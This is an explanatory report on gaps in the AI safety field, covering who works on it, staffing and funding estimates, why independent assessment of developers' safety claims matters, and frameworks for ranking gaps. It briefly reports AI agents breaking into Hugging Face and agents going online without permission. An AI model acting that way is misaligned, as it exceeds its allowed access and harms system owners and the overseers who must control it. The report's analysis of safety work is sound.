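# Independent assessment of AI safety claims, and the other gaps that most need new organisations

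## Who works on AI safety, and what counts as a gap

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. The harm might come from people, as when a criminal uses a chatbot to plan a cyberattack, or from the system itself, if it acts against its developers' wishes and they cannot stop it. Much of the field's technical research addresses the second danger by trying to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, which is called alignment.

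Alignment is difficult because developers train modern AI systems rather than write their behaviour line by line. They train a very large network on data, reward it for good results and then test it to find out what it has learned. Singh noted in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (2026) that researchers have no method that guarantees how an advanced system will behave in unfamiliar situations. Alignment also gets harder as systems become more capable. If AI became superintelligent, meaning far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, people might not be able to tell whether its answers were good.

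The few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models are usually called frontier developers. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Frontier developers also employ a good share of the people who try to make those models safe, so many of the people best placed to judge a model work for the company that sells it.

### The kinds of organisation

Developers' own safety teams are closest to the systems. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, they study how models behave and build safeguards against misuse. Anthropic also publishes an 84-page set of moral guidelines for Claude, written mostly by one person, according to *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a March 2026 Bloomberg column in Mint.

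Non-profit research groups work outside the companies, though often with their cooperation. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) runs evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* describes METR's measurements of the length of tasks an AI agent can finish alone, and a 2026 risk assessment involving Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

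Governments have set up their own testing institutes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) checks models for dangerous abilities before release. Neither AISI nor its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, can require testing, so developers take part voluntarily. Founders Pledge (2026), a charity that advises donors, says both institutes do excellent work with small teams.

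For-profit testers sell safety tests and defences for AI systems. Gray Swan AI, for instance, attacks language models to find prompts that get past their safeguards, and sells tools that block such prompts. Such firms stand to earn much more if laws start to require audits, which check a developer's systems, records and practices against stated claims or standards.

Advocacy groups try to change law and policy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a lobbying group founded by a former congressman, has 34 employees in Washington and probably spends more than $20 million a year. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes*, a 2026 post by a contractor who mapped the field, credits the group with defeating an AI initiative by Senator Ted Cruz.

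Funders pay for most of the work outside companies and governments. The largest is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. It gave a grant of about $36 million to Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep control of AI systems that may not be trustworthy. After OpenAI's agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers spent six days investigating on OpenAI's premises, as TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* (2026) reports.

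### How large the field is

No complete public count of the AI safety field exists for 2026. The most ambitious attempt was a mapping project for MATS Research, a programme that trains AI safety researchers. Over several weeks in the spring, a contractor tried to find every organisation in the field and estimate each one's headcount and yearly spending, almost entirely from public information. MATS owns the data and planned to publish the totals in a formal report later in the year, but the report does not seem to have appeared by early November.

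The contractor's *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026) contains no totals, but it shows how such counts go wrong. One man was listed in senior positions at four organisations because he had funded them, so adding up the team pages would count him four times. It would also miss the contractor, who appeared on none of them. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative helps Coefficient administer grants and handles expenses for 26 research groups, so the same money could be counted twice, and some of its projects have nothing to do with AI. Many other sites consist of a mission statement and a contact address, with no visible work.

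The latest full headcount, McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), is a year older. It lists 67 active organisations with about 600 full-time equivalents in technical research, and 45 to 49 organisations (the table and the text disagree) with about 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. Five names appear on both lists, which leaves roughly 110 separate organisations. McAleese estimated the staff of each one by looking at its team page, LinkedIn and published output, then making "an intuitive guess".

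Readers of the post thought the guesses were too low. One pointed out that each revision had raised the figures for past years, and inferred that the current technical count might be short by 50 to 100 per cent. McAleese replied that part of the rise came from a change of method, because the new model counts each organisation as having had its current number of staff since it opened. That is a fair reply, but the same assumption inflates the figures for early years, which makes the field's growth look slower than it was.

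The estimates diverge most for the developers. McAleese counted 105 people across OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Glass.ai, the business-intelligence firm behind Mint's figures, found 373 at those three companies and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. It searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. Definitions probably explain much of the difference. McAleese included teams that work full time on technical safety or on interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings), plus some governance staff. Glass.ai also included people who protect users' mental health, fellows on temporary contracts and participants in bug bounty schemes.

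The best available way to estimate the numbers for late 2026 is to extend McAleese's count at the growth rates in the post, 21 per cent a year for technical staff and about 30 per cent for the rest. That gives about 1,400 people at some 140 organisations. If the sceptical reader was right about technical staff, the number of people is closer to 1,750 to 2,100.

Money is easier to follow, because funders announce it. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which the grant platform Manifund updated on 1 November, gives these figures:

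| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m |
| Seven smaller funders | about $32m | about $138m |
| Sum of the rows | about $566m | about $1.85bn |

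The sum for 2026 is almost certainly too high. Coefficient's billion is for catastrophic risks of every kind. Manifund could identify about $530 million in 2026 grants, with $287 million in Coefficient's public database and at least $240 million in three awards missing from it, one of which covers two years. The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalising a little over $130 million in grants, but it has not published a list of them. Replacing the forecasts with these two lower figures reduces the total to about $1.26 billion. Some money is also counted twice, because funders give through one another. A range of $1.2 billion to $1.9 billion seems fair. Anthropic's stock-market listing may bring a good deal more, and KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* examines that prospect.

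Even the individual rows are uncertain. The July version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimated Longview's giving for 2026 by doubling six months' growth in a total on Longview's website. That implies about $350 million, but by November the figure was $200 million.

All this is philanthropy, so it leaves out what developers pay their own safety teams, what governments spend on their institutes, and what investors put into companies. Investment could be far larger than everything else combined. Safe Superintelligence, whose only stated product is a safe superintelligence, has raised a reported $8 billion, according to Singh. The MATS contractor found no public output from it beyond a 217-word manifesto and a link for job applicants. Whether that money counts as AI safety spending depends on the definition, and counting it would multiply the total several times.

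### What counts as a gap

A gap is work that would reduce serious AI risk and that nobody does at the scale or quality needed. Neglect alone is not enough, since people may be neglecting the work because it is useless. There are three kinds of gap, and they need different remedies.

Some kinds of work are not done by anyone. China, for example, has no large private funder of independent AI safety work comparable to Coefficient Giving. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* observes that one or two of the country's 539 billionaires could finance a sizable community of researchers, yet a graduate who worries about AI risk is expected to find a "real" job. The main obstacle is legal. China's Charity Law of 2016 puts charity work under the leadership of the Communist Party, and the state wants private money to support services it has approved, not independent groups that set their own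 agenda. So a newcomer can't always fill a gap with money alone, even when the gap is real and well understood.

Claims that nobody is doing something also deserve some suspicion, because they often mean that the speaker hasn't heard of anyone doing it. The MATS contractor had never come across Americans for Responsible Innovation, which has 34 staff, and cited a website that seemed dormant before learning that its owners might be working quietly. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake, because a website with the right mission statement can make an area look covered when nobody is working on it.

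Other work is being done, but by too few people, and independent evaluation of frontier models is the clearest example. McAleese counted about 31 staff at METR, and Business Standard reports that its chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said it struggles to hire enough researchers despite the money it has raised. Too few people have the skills to test these systems, and a larger grant would not fix that by itself.

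The third kind of gap is work that only people with a stake in the result carry out. It is easy to miss because the work may be plentiful and good. For example, developers hold the records of how many of their staff work on safety. They declined to give the Bloomberg columnist figures. When Glass.ai produced an estimate from outside, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic objected that it was too low, but again declined to supply a better one. They may well be right, but nobody outside can tell. If Anthropic doubled its safety staff, it would get more safety work done, but this gap would remain because there would still be nobody without a stake who could look at the records.

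### Why a company's word about itself carries less weight

The most important work of this third kind is checking safety claims. A safety claim is a developer's statement that a system, a safeguard or its own conduct keeps a stated risk acceptably low. "This model gives a novice no useful help with a biological weapon" is a claim about a system, and "Our filter stops nearly all such requests" is a claim about a safeguard. Claims about conduct tend to be vaguer. Anthropic replied to Glass.ai that safety runs through all its key teams, but nobody could test that claim as it stands because Anthropic didn't specify a risk or a level of risk.

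Why should an outsider's finding count for more? A little probability makes the reason exact. The odds that a system is safe, after someone has called it safe, equal the odds beforehand multiplied by a ratio:

P(they call it safe, if it is safe) ÷ P(they call it safe, if it is not)

The denominator of that fraction, the chance that an unsafe system is called safe, matters most. Suppose that 80 per cent of systems of some type are safe, which makes the odds 4 to 1. If a developer announces "safe" for 95 per cent of its safe systems and 70 per cent of its unsafe ones, the ratio is about 1.36, and the announcement raises the probability of safety from 80 per cent to only 84. If an outside assessor passes 90 per cent of safe systems and 20 per cent of unsafe ones, the ratio is 4.5, and a pass raises the probability to about 95 per cent. These numbers are invented, but in general a statement that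 a company would make whether or not its system was safe is very weak evidence of safety.

The developer can arrive at its 70 per cent without anyone lying, because it chooses which tests to run, how hard to push the model in them, which results to publish and how low a risk is low enough. It makes those choices while trying to sell a product and stay ahead of rivals. TNW quotes Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, as saying of the developers that "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves".

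By the same arithmetic, a developer's admission of a problem is strong evidence that its system is unsafe. In the example, a developer admits to a problem with 30 per cent of its unsafe systems and only 5 per cent of its safe ones. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had gone online without permission (Texas Public Radio, *The AI safety debate is confusing*, 2026). Those disclosures needed much less outside confirmation than an assurance of safety would have.

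Developers have a serious argument on their side, because they know their systems far better than any outsider does and have the staff and computing power to test them at length. An outsider with little access will miss a lot. Testing is also an immature science for everyone. According to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026), the International AI Safety Report of February 2026, by more than 100 experts, describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that results on standard tests do not reliably predict risk in real use. If the outside assessor gets only a brief look and passes 80 per cent of unsafe systems instead of 20, the ratio drops to about 1.1, and the outsider's pass is weaker evidence than the company's own word.

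## Drawing up the candidates from published lists

Independent assessment is only one of the gaps a new organisation could fill. Anyone about to commit a few million dollars, or several years of work, should compare it with others. The quickest way to find them is to collect the lists in which funders and researchers describe the work they want done. The result is a longlist of plausible gaps, with who proposed each one and when, to be ranked later.

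### Who wrote the lists, and why

Luke Muehlhauser leads Coefficient Giving's AI governance and policy team. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* (December 2025), posted under the name lukeprog, he wrote that perhaps most of the activities that would help transformative AI go well had no significant project behind them. Transformative AI is AI powerful enough to remake the economy and society. He gave seven examples of such activities and blamed the gaps mainly on a shortage of promising applications.

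Coefficient responds with what Muehlhauser calls active grantmaking. Its staff sketch an organisation that would fill a gap, look for a founder, and persuade that person to take the money and adapt the plan to their own strengths. This takes much more staff time than judging applications, so he was hiring recruiters. The deadline was six days away, and a successful referral earned $5,000. The seven gaps were part of this job advertisement, and he didn't explain how he chose them.

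In September 2026 the funder made the same appeal to the public in Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* (2026), a call for people to start ambitious AI safety initiatives. Coefficient Giving's *About Project Tailwind* makes the case by comparing AI with older industries. Aviation has certification authorities and incident investigators, and finance has independent auditors and deposit insurance, but until recently AI had nothing like them. *Open Thread 451* (2026), on the blog Astral Codex Ten, quotes funding of up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation at scale. An idea needs one backer to get onto Tailwind's list. Coefficient Giving's *Build something important* says that every initiative has the support of a grantmaker who has considered the problem and would like to pay someone to solve it.

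In an earlier call for proposals, the same funder, then named Open Philanthropy, warned that third-party evaluators already had trouble getting access to AI systems and that tighter security would make this harder. It asked for work on better technical infrastructure, methods for evaluations and audits, and agreed terms of access.

Astralis Foundation is a smaller funder with a narrower interest. Its *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) offered about $10 million, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million, for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer. These countries might, for example, supply independent evaluators or neutral parties to verify agreements between the United States and China. Applications closed on 23 October, and Astralis promised final decisions within eight weeks, so it may not pick the last winners until mid-December.

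*AI safety landscape and strategic gaps*, by Michael Dickens, is a list that does not come from a funder. Dickens asks what could make transformative AI go well and which high-priority projects deserve more attention, and he presents his answers as his own, not those of the research organisation Rethink Priorities. One of his gaps is work to make AI systems take animal welfare into account, which he says gets less than 5 per cent of AI safety resources. That limit is loose, because 5 per cent of the philanthropic money counted for 2025 would be about $28 million, enough to pay for several organisations.

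All these lists involve a lot of quick judgement. Three researchers looking for projects to incubate in 2023 spent about 100 hours in total setting priorities, and between a few minutes and an hour on each idea. That is a sensible way to start a search, but an hour is too short to find out who is already working on an idea.

### The gaps side by side

The table lists the entries side by side. A dash means that none of the grants Coefficient named when it launched Tailwind was clearly for that gap, though other money may have gone to it.

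| Gap | Who has listed it | What has changed since |
|---|---|---|
| Independent assessment of AI developers | Open Philanthropy, Astralis Foundation | A new institute, and a pledge by six companies |
| AI policy work in neglected countries | Muehlhauser, Astralis Foundation | Astralis's $10m call |
| Ways to verify international agreements on AI | Muehlhauser, Astralis Foundation | Astralis's $10m call |
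| Tools to detect dangerous AI behaviour in real use | Muehlhauser | – |
| Security against theft of AI models | Muehlhauser | – |
| Better written specifications of how models should behave | Muehlhauser | – |
| Ways for companies and countries to de-escalate | Muehlhauser | – |
| Tracking and reporting of AI incidents | Muehlhauser | – |
| AI that takes account of animals | Dickens | – |
| Aligning systems far more capable than today's | Not one of Muehlhauser's seven | $160m for one new organisation, $10m for another |

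Three gaps appear twice, and Astralis supplies one of the two mentions each time. That is weaker support than it looks, because Astralis covers what middle powers could usefully do and does not claim that evaluation or verification is what the whole field most lacks.

Independent assessment has moved furthest among the recurring gaps. In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former head of policy at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which calls for independent safety audits of frontier models. It had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it sought to fund 14 staff for two years, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). In September executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how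 evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). If the companies keep it, the shortage of assessors will get worse before it eases, because all six will be competing for the same few people.

Muehlhauser's seven examples do not include the alignment of far more capable systems, which has since attracted the largest grant. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) announces $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment organisation, and an initial $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is founding to bring mathematicians into AI safety. Resolution describes aligning superintelligence as "the project of our time" in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Coefficient approved the institute's grant 12 days after its first conversation with Tsimerman. The institute hopes to employ 10 to 30 mathematicians by January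 and 30 to 100 by September 2027, according to *Open Thread 451*.

The same post names two more grants, of over $70 million for Redwood Research and $68 million for Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI. The four grants total more than $300 million, and none obviously matches an entry on Muehlhauser's list. Redwood's research on controlling untrustworthy systems comes closest, since it overlaps with detecting dangerous behaviour. We would expect this pattern if Muehlhauser was right about founders, because a funder can expand a team it knows, or back a famous mathematician, much faster than it can find someone to start an organisation. However, the post may have left out smaller grants that fit the list better.

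Lists also go out of date faster than they used to. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, and it expects to pass $1 billion for the year. Manifund took the billion to cover all catastrophic risks, but Coefficient Giving counts biosecurity separately, so the billion is for AI. If Coefficient Giving's account is right, philanthropic giving for 2026 probably falls in the upper half of the range of $1.2 billion to $1.9 billion, though some of the money is for later years. Either way, a gap that existed in December 2025 needs to be checked again.

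### How a list can mislead

A funder's list describes what that funder can pay for. *Open Thread 451* points out that some partisan organisations, and especially political candidates, cannot accept certain kinds of institutional money and need small donors. Such work is unlikely to appear in a foundation's call for founders, however useful. Small projects are at a disadvantage too. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a member of Coefficient's staff writes that dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars over several years, but that most of it has to wait for a tiny number of advisers who can find and vet projects. An adviser with so little time will naturally prefer one plan that can absorb $10 million to a hundred that need $100,000 each.

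An entry on these lists doesn't prove that nobody is doing the work. The phrase "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns" appears on Tailwind's landing page, but on the page listing the initiatives, Coefficient Giving explains that it wants to support more work on each problem, including by existing teams, and that a listing doesn't mean nobody is working on it. Muehlhauser similarly concedes in a footnote that some of his gaps "see some ongoing activity", though far less than he would like. Both lists are better read as statements that a knowledgeable person would pay for more work, which supports enlarging an existing team as much as founding a new one.

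Good applications may also be lacking because able people looked at a problem and found it intractable, or because those who work on it get their money elsewhere, so the lack doesn't show that nobody is doing the work. One reader replied to Muehlhauser's post that they had been doing this kind of work at their own expense for years, and offered to compare notes with whoever got the job.

Omissions are just as hard to interpret. Muehlhauser runs a governance and policy team, which may be why alignment research isn't among his examples. The researchers choosing projects to incubate in 2023 left some of the ideas they considered most promising off their public list, because those ideas were confidential, sensitive or particularly risky. Someone's best candidate may therefore never be published, so a longlist should also include gaps that come from conversations.

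Agreement between lists is also easy to overrate, because the authors know one another. Muehlhauser's examples, Tailwind and the earlier call for work on outside assessment all come from one funder. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that one candidate in five is a real gap, and that a well-informed author lists 60 per cent of the real gaps and 20 per cent of the others. Finding a candidate on one list then raises the probability that it is real from 20 per cent to about 43 per cent. A second author who listed it independently would raise the probability to about 69 per cent. If the second author got the idea from the first, the probability stays at about 43 per cent, however many other people repeat the idea. Five lists by colleagues can therefore be worth little more than one. Agreement between two people who disagree about most things is much better evidence.

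### How to check an entry

Entries usually need rewording first. One of Muehlhauser's reads "Projects to build a more robust incident tracking and reporting ecosystem", which is too vague for anyone to reply that they already do it. The person checking should rewrite it as a job with an output and a user, so that a team can say yes or no. It might become "a public record of cases in which an AI agent broke into someone else's system, detailed enough for other developers to prevent a repeat".

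The next step is to search for existing teams, counting only those that have produced something. The reader who had been working at their own expense maintains an online map of AI safety organisations, which is a good place to begin. *We're building grantmaking.ai* describes a planned public database of projects that need money. Its makers are testing it with a $1 million round of grants between $5,000 and $50,000, so it may turn up groups too small for a large funder to notice. Funders' own databases help as well, though Coefficient's public one is incomplete. Searching under several terms also helps, because teams may call the same work "audit", "evaluation" or "assurance".

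The next step is to ask those teams what work they have turned down in the past six months and why, because the remedy depends on the reason. A team that refused work for lack of money needs a grant. If it couldn't hire, a new organisation would be competing for the same scarce people. If a developer refused it access, extra money and staff may achieve little until the terms of access change. Sometimes a team declined because it thought the work was pointless, and that opinion is worth hearing before anyone spends years on the idea. Existing teams may also prefer that the money came to them, so it helps to ask for particular projects they refused, which are harder to make up than a general complaint about resources.

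Finally, the people who would use the output should say what they would do differently if they had it. For independent assessment, these could include governments, investors and insurers as well as the developers. Brundage told Fortune that there could be several ways to get AI companies to hire auditors. The AI Underwriting Company, an insurance start-up, has donated to AVERI, and a donation from a potential user is better evidence of demand than another entry on a list. Users may also want something else. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood, told NPR that it is very hard to make test results informative about settings that weren't tested. An insurer who agreed with him might prefer an inspection of the company's safeguards to more tests of the same kind.

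This check narrows the entry for independent assessment. Several organisations already do some of the work, but skilled testers are scarce, and NPR found that outside evaluators, who have no uniform set of rules to rely on, are in a weak position with the companies they assess. The longlist entry is therefore a shortage of skilled assessors who can insist on seeing what they need and publish what they find.

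## Criteria for judging which gap matters most

A funder can rank the ten gaps on the longlist by how much good an extra dollar would do in each, and a founder can rank them by how much good an extra year of work would do. Almost nobody can estimate either figure directly for a gap like treaty verification, so people who compare problems usually break the estimate into parts that are easier to guess.

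### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a guide from an organisation that gives career advice, credits Coefficient Giving with creating the usual method. It has three parts, each of them a ratio. Importance is the good done per percentage of the problem solved. Tractability is the percentage of the problem solved per percentage increase in resources. Neglectedness is the percentage increase in resources that an extra dollar brings, which is larger where people spend little. Multiplied together, they give:

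(good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar) = good done ÷ extra dollar

The percentages cancel, leaving the figure the funder wanted. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* points out that this is true regardless of how returns change as spending grows. The formula therefore makes no assumptions about the world, and so it can't predict anything until someone supplies the numbers.

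In practice, people answer three simpler questions: how good it would be to solve the whole problem, what share of it doubling the resources would solve, and how much the world already spends on it. The second question replaced an older qualitative score. As a rough guide, *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* suggests that doubling the resources might remove 10 to 100 per cent of the damage where progress is easy, and only 1 per cent where it is slow.

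Suppose two gaps are each worth 100 units of good if solved. Gap A receives $200 million a year, and doubling that would solve 10 per cent of the problem. Gap B receives $20 million a year, and doubling that would solve 4 per cent.

| | Gap A | Gap B |
|---|---|---|
| Good done per 1% of the problem solved | 1 unit | 1 unit |
| Share solved per 1% more resources | 0.1% | 0.04% |
| Increase in resources per extra $1m | 0.5% | 5% |
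| Good done per extra $1m | 0.05 units | 0.2 units |
| Good done by an extra $10m | 0.5 units | 2 units |

Gap B scores four times better than Gap A, even though its problem is harder, because $10 million is half of B's current budget but only a twentieth of A's.

A fourfold lead is small by 80,000 Hours' standards. 80,000 Hours scores each part on a logarithmic scale, where two points mean a factor of ten, so that people can add the scores instead of multiplying. B leads by about 1.2 points on that scale. 80,000 Hours considers a lead of three points or less a close call, and is reasonably confident only when the lead reaches four points, a factor of 100.

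The importance of different problems is easiest to compare when they are all measured on the same scale. 80,000 Hours offers exchange rates between years of healthy life, economic output and the risk of extinction, but calls the trade-offs extremely uncertain, and they depend heavily on a person's values. This difficulty does not arise for most of the longlist, because nearly all of its entries aim to reduce serious harm to people from AI. The exception is Dickens's proposal to make AI take account of animals. Its rank will depend mainly on how much the person ranking it cares about animals.

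How neglected a problem looks depends on what is counted. 80,000 Hours usually counts only deliberate work on the problem. If other people make progress on it incidentally, 80,000 Hours lowers the tractability score, because they will already have tried many of the promising ideas. It also measures both money and staff, and uses whichever makes the problem look more crowded. In a gap such as independent assessment, where skilled testers are scarcer than money, this rule would make the gap look well served if it had a large budget that nobody could spend. Neglectedness is therefore worth calculating per tester as well as per dollar.

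### How quickly returns fall

The table treats every dollar in a doubling as equally productive, but people tend to do the best available work first. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford, has argued that returns in a field with many different problems tend to be logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of resources adds about the same benefit.

Suppose a field has as many problems needing 10 to 100 days of work as problems needing 100 to 1,000. The harder batch costs ten times as much to finish. If hard and easy problems are equally valuable on average, solving either batch does the same amount of good. Each tenfold increase in spending therefore adds as much benefit as the one before, and the same is true of each doubling.

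On this assumption, the extra $10 million does about 0.7 units of good in gap A and 2.3 in gap B. Both figures rise because the early dollars in a doubling do more than the late ones, but B's lead narrows from 4 times to 3.3 times. Once B's budget reaches $80 million a year, an extra dollar does as much good in A as in B. A funder with up to $60 million a year to add should therefore give it all to B, and one with more should divide the excess between the two.

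Returns can also fall more slowly than the logarithmic approximation implies. Cotton-Barratt modelled a field of 100 equally valuable problems, each 5 per cent harder than the last, in which people work on all of them at once because they can't tell which are easy. Doubling total effort from 1,000 to 2,000 units reduced the value of a further unit by a factor of 1.4, whereas logarithmic returns would have halved it. With 200 problems the factor was 1.9, so the approximation improves as the range of difficulty widens.

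He warns that the approximation can break down near the start or end of a field, and most gaps on the longlist are in fields near their start. It also fails when one discovery is worth far more than all the others. 80,000 Hours thinks returns are more likely to increase within an organisation than across a whole problem. An audit firm, for example, might need testers, lawyers and secure computers before it could finish its first audit, so it might achieve nothing with its first million dollars but a great deal with its third. A funder who spread small grants across several such firms could end up with no audits.

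Work on some problems brings no benefit until it is complete. For those problems, the estimate that matters is how much the extra money raises the chance of eventual success. 80,000 Hours scores a 10 per cent chance of solving a whole problem the same as a certainty of solving a tenth of it.

### Objections to the framework

People split good done per dollar into three ratios because the parts are easier to estimate than the whole. A funder can look up roughly what a field spends and argue sensibly about what doubling it would achieve, but few people have any intuition about the good done per dollar of treaty verification. Some critics consider the split needless because the middle terms cancel, so any quantity, however irrelevant, could replace them without changing the answer. They are right about the algebra but overlook this practical reason for the split.

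False precision is a more serious worry. A comparison of two gaps uses six guesses. If a typical guess is wrong by a factor of three, and the errors are independent, the comparison would typically be wrong by a factor of about 15. Gap B's fourfold lead would then be very weak evidence that it matters more.

80,000 Hours largely accepts this. Its scores imply that some problems are 10,000 times more effective to work on than others, a difference it doesn't believe. It replies that true differences are often so large that even inaccurate measurements could be a better guide than intuition, and that written assumptions are easier for others to criticise. The first argument is stronger for the comparisons 80,000 Hours usually makes than for this longlist. Its example compares global health, which gets about $300 billion a year, with factory farming, which gets less than $100 million. Gaps within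 AI safety draw on the same few funders and small workforce, so they probably differ much less.

The result also depends on how the problems are divided. 80,000 Hours admits that carefully chosen narrow problems tend to rank higher than broad ones, and that a motivated person could exploit this. For example, "combating malaria" will look more pressing than "global health". Some of that difference is real, because malaria is an unusually promising part of global health.

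The error comes from using one definition of a gap to measure its value and another to measure its budget. If gap A is split into ten equal parts, each worth 10 units and receiving $20 million, an extra $10 million for one part raises its budget by half and solves 5 per cent of it. That is worth 0.5 units, as before, so dividing a gap consistently doesn't change the result. But anyone who counts only one part's $20 million budget while still valuing the gap at 100 units will get 5 units, ten times too many. This mistake would be easy to make with independent assessment, by crediting it with all the harm that better checking could prevent while counting only what non-profit evaluators spend, even though government institutes and commercial testers prevent some of the same harm.

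Defining a problem more broadly can also inflate its score. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* argues that tractability varies much less than importance does. If returns are logarithmic, a problem ten times less tractable than another needs ten doublings of resources, about a thousandfold increase, to make the progress that the other makes with one. Few solvable problems are that intractable. However, the argument assumes that somebody has a feasible plan. Without one, an advocate can attach a vast and hopeless goal to a modest project, multiply the project's importance by 1,000, divide its tractability by the supposed maximum of 100, and claim that the project is ten times better. Counting only the part of the problem that the proposed work could affect prevents this.

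The formula doesn't work for a gap with no funding, because any increase from zero is infinite in percentage terms. 80,000 Hours avoids this by assuming that every problem receives at least $1 million a year unless a comprehensive search has shown otherwise.

Assessors can also count neglect three times, because a neglected problem may also look important because it remains unsolved, and tractable because nobody has tried the obvious remedies. They can avoid this by asking how important and how tractable each problem would be if all of them received the same funding.

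The importance, tractability and neglectedness (ITN) framework is often unnecessary. *Should you still use the ITN framework?* recommends Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations from a few guessed quantities and can follow the framework's three ratios or use a different breakdown. A Fermi estimate is usually better for judging a specific proposal. A funder considering a team of 12 can estimate what those 12 people would produce without knowing the size of the whole problem.

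The framework is still useful at an earlier stage, for choosing which proposals deserve that much attention. *Understanding and evaluating EA's cause prioritisation*, which discusses the effective altruism movement's methods, quotes a passage describing the framework as "simply a heuristic". According to the passage, highly ranked causes contain many ineffective projects, and low-ranked causes may contain outstanding opportunities.

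### Corrections for delay and replacement

A direct estimate for a new organisation must account for time, which the three ratios leave out. Much of an organisation's value lies in the decisions it informs, such as whether a company should release a model or what a law should require. Suppose those decisions are spread evenly over the next 48 months, and the organisation needs 18 months to hire people, obtain access and produce something useful. It can then inform only the decisions made in the remaining 30 months, or 62.5 per cent of the total.

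Now suppose that someone else would have filled the gap at month 30. The organisation makes a difference only between months 18 and 30, which is 12 months out of 48. Its counterfactual value, meaning the difference it makes compared with what would have happened without it, falls to 25 per cent of what an instant and irreplaceable organisation would have. The general rule is:

counterfactual share = (month when someone else would fill the gap − month when the organisation becomes useful) ÷ months over which the decisions fall

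The share is zero if the other party would arrive before the organisation became useful. If nobody else would arrive in time, the calculation uses the last month of the period instead of the month of replacement.

These corrections can change a ranking. If gap B needs a new organisation, its 2 units fall to 1.25 after correcting for delay and to 0.5 after correcting for replacement. Gap B then only ties with gap A, if A's money goes to an existing team that can use it at once and would not have received it otherwise.

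Few people can name the month in which a rival would appear, but they may be able to give a probability. If there is a 50 per cent chance of a rival appearing at month 30, the expected share is about 44 per cent. Speed also matters proportionally more when a rival is likely. Becoming useful six months earlier raises the share by a fifth, from 62.5 to 75 per cent, if no rival appears, and by half, from 25 to 37.5 per cent, if one does.

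Spreading decisions evenly over the period is a simplifying assumption. Suppose instead that decisions in the final 12 months carry half of the total importance. The organisation that is useful from month 18 is then in time for 75 per cent of the total, but if someone else would have arrived at month 30, it adds only about 17 per cent. So a founder who thinks the crucial decisions are still years away should worry less about a slow start and more about whether someone else would fill the gap anyway.

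As one rule of thumb for neglectedness, 80,000 Hours suggests asking how likely it is that someone else will step in, but it says it has no general way to account for future effort. Anyone who has already lowered a gap's rating because newcomers are expected would count them twice by lowering it again for the same reason.

A gap's presence on a funder's list is a sign that another team would probably fill it if the founder didn't. A founder who takes up one of Coefficient Giving's Tailwind ideas, for example, may be only slightly ahead of another applicant, so it would be sensible to ask the funder how many credible teams have applied. But if the other team would go on to fill a different gap, the founder deserves some credit for freeing it to do so, and the 25 per cent is too low.

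### Work that depends on other work

The framework also scores each gap as though the others would stay as they are, but progress on one gap can make progress on another more valuable. An assessor's finding does little good if nobody can act on it. For example, if an assessor catches half of the dangerous faults in new models, and someone with the power to delay a release acts on a tenth of its findings, together they stop 5 per cent of the dangerous releases.

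If an assessor finds half of the safety problems in AI systems and decision-makers act on 10 per cent of its findings, only 5 per cent of the problems are both found and acted on. Perfecting the assessor's methods would raise that share to 10 per cent, while persuading decision-makers to act on 60 per cent of findings would raise it to 30 per cent. Doing both would raise it to 60 per cent, a gain of 55 percentage points, compared with 30 points for the two separate gains added together. A funder who scored the projects separately would therefore undervalue doing both, and might spend years improving tests whose results are rarely acted on.

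80,000 Hours recommends that people who coordinate think of their work as a portfolio. They first consider how their group would ideally divide its people among the problems, and then which way the present division should move. In the example, someone who can improve tests should first find out whether anyone is working on the power to act on the results.

A gap's value also depends on who fills it. 80,000 Hours gives up to four points for personal fit, equivalent to a factor of 100, which would outweigh most differences between gaps on the longlist.

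### Possible harm

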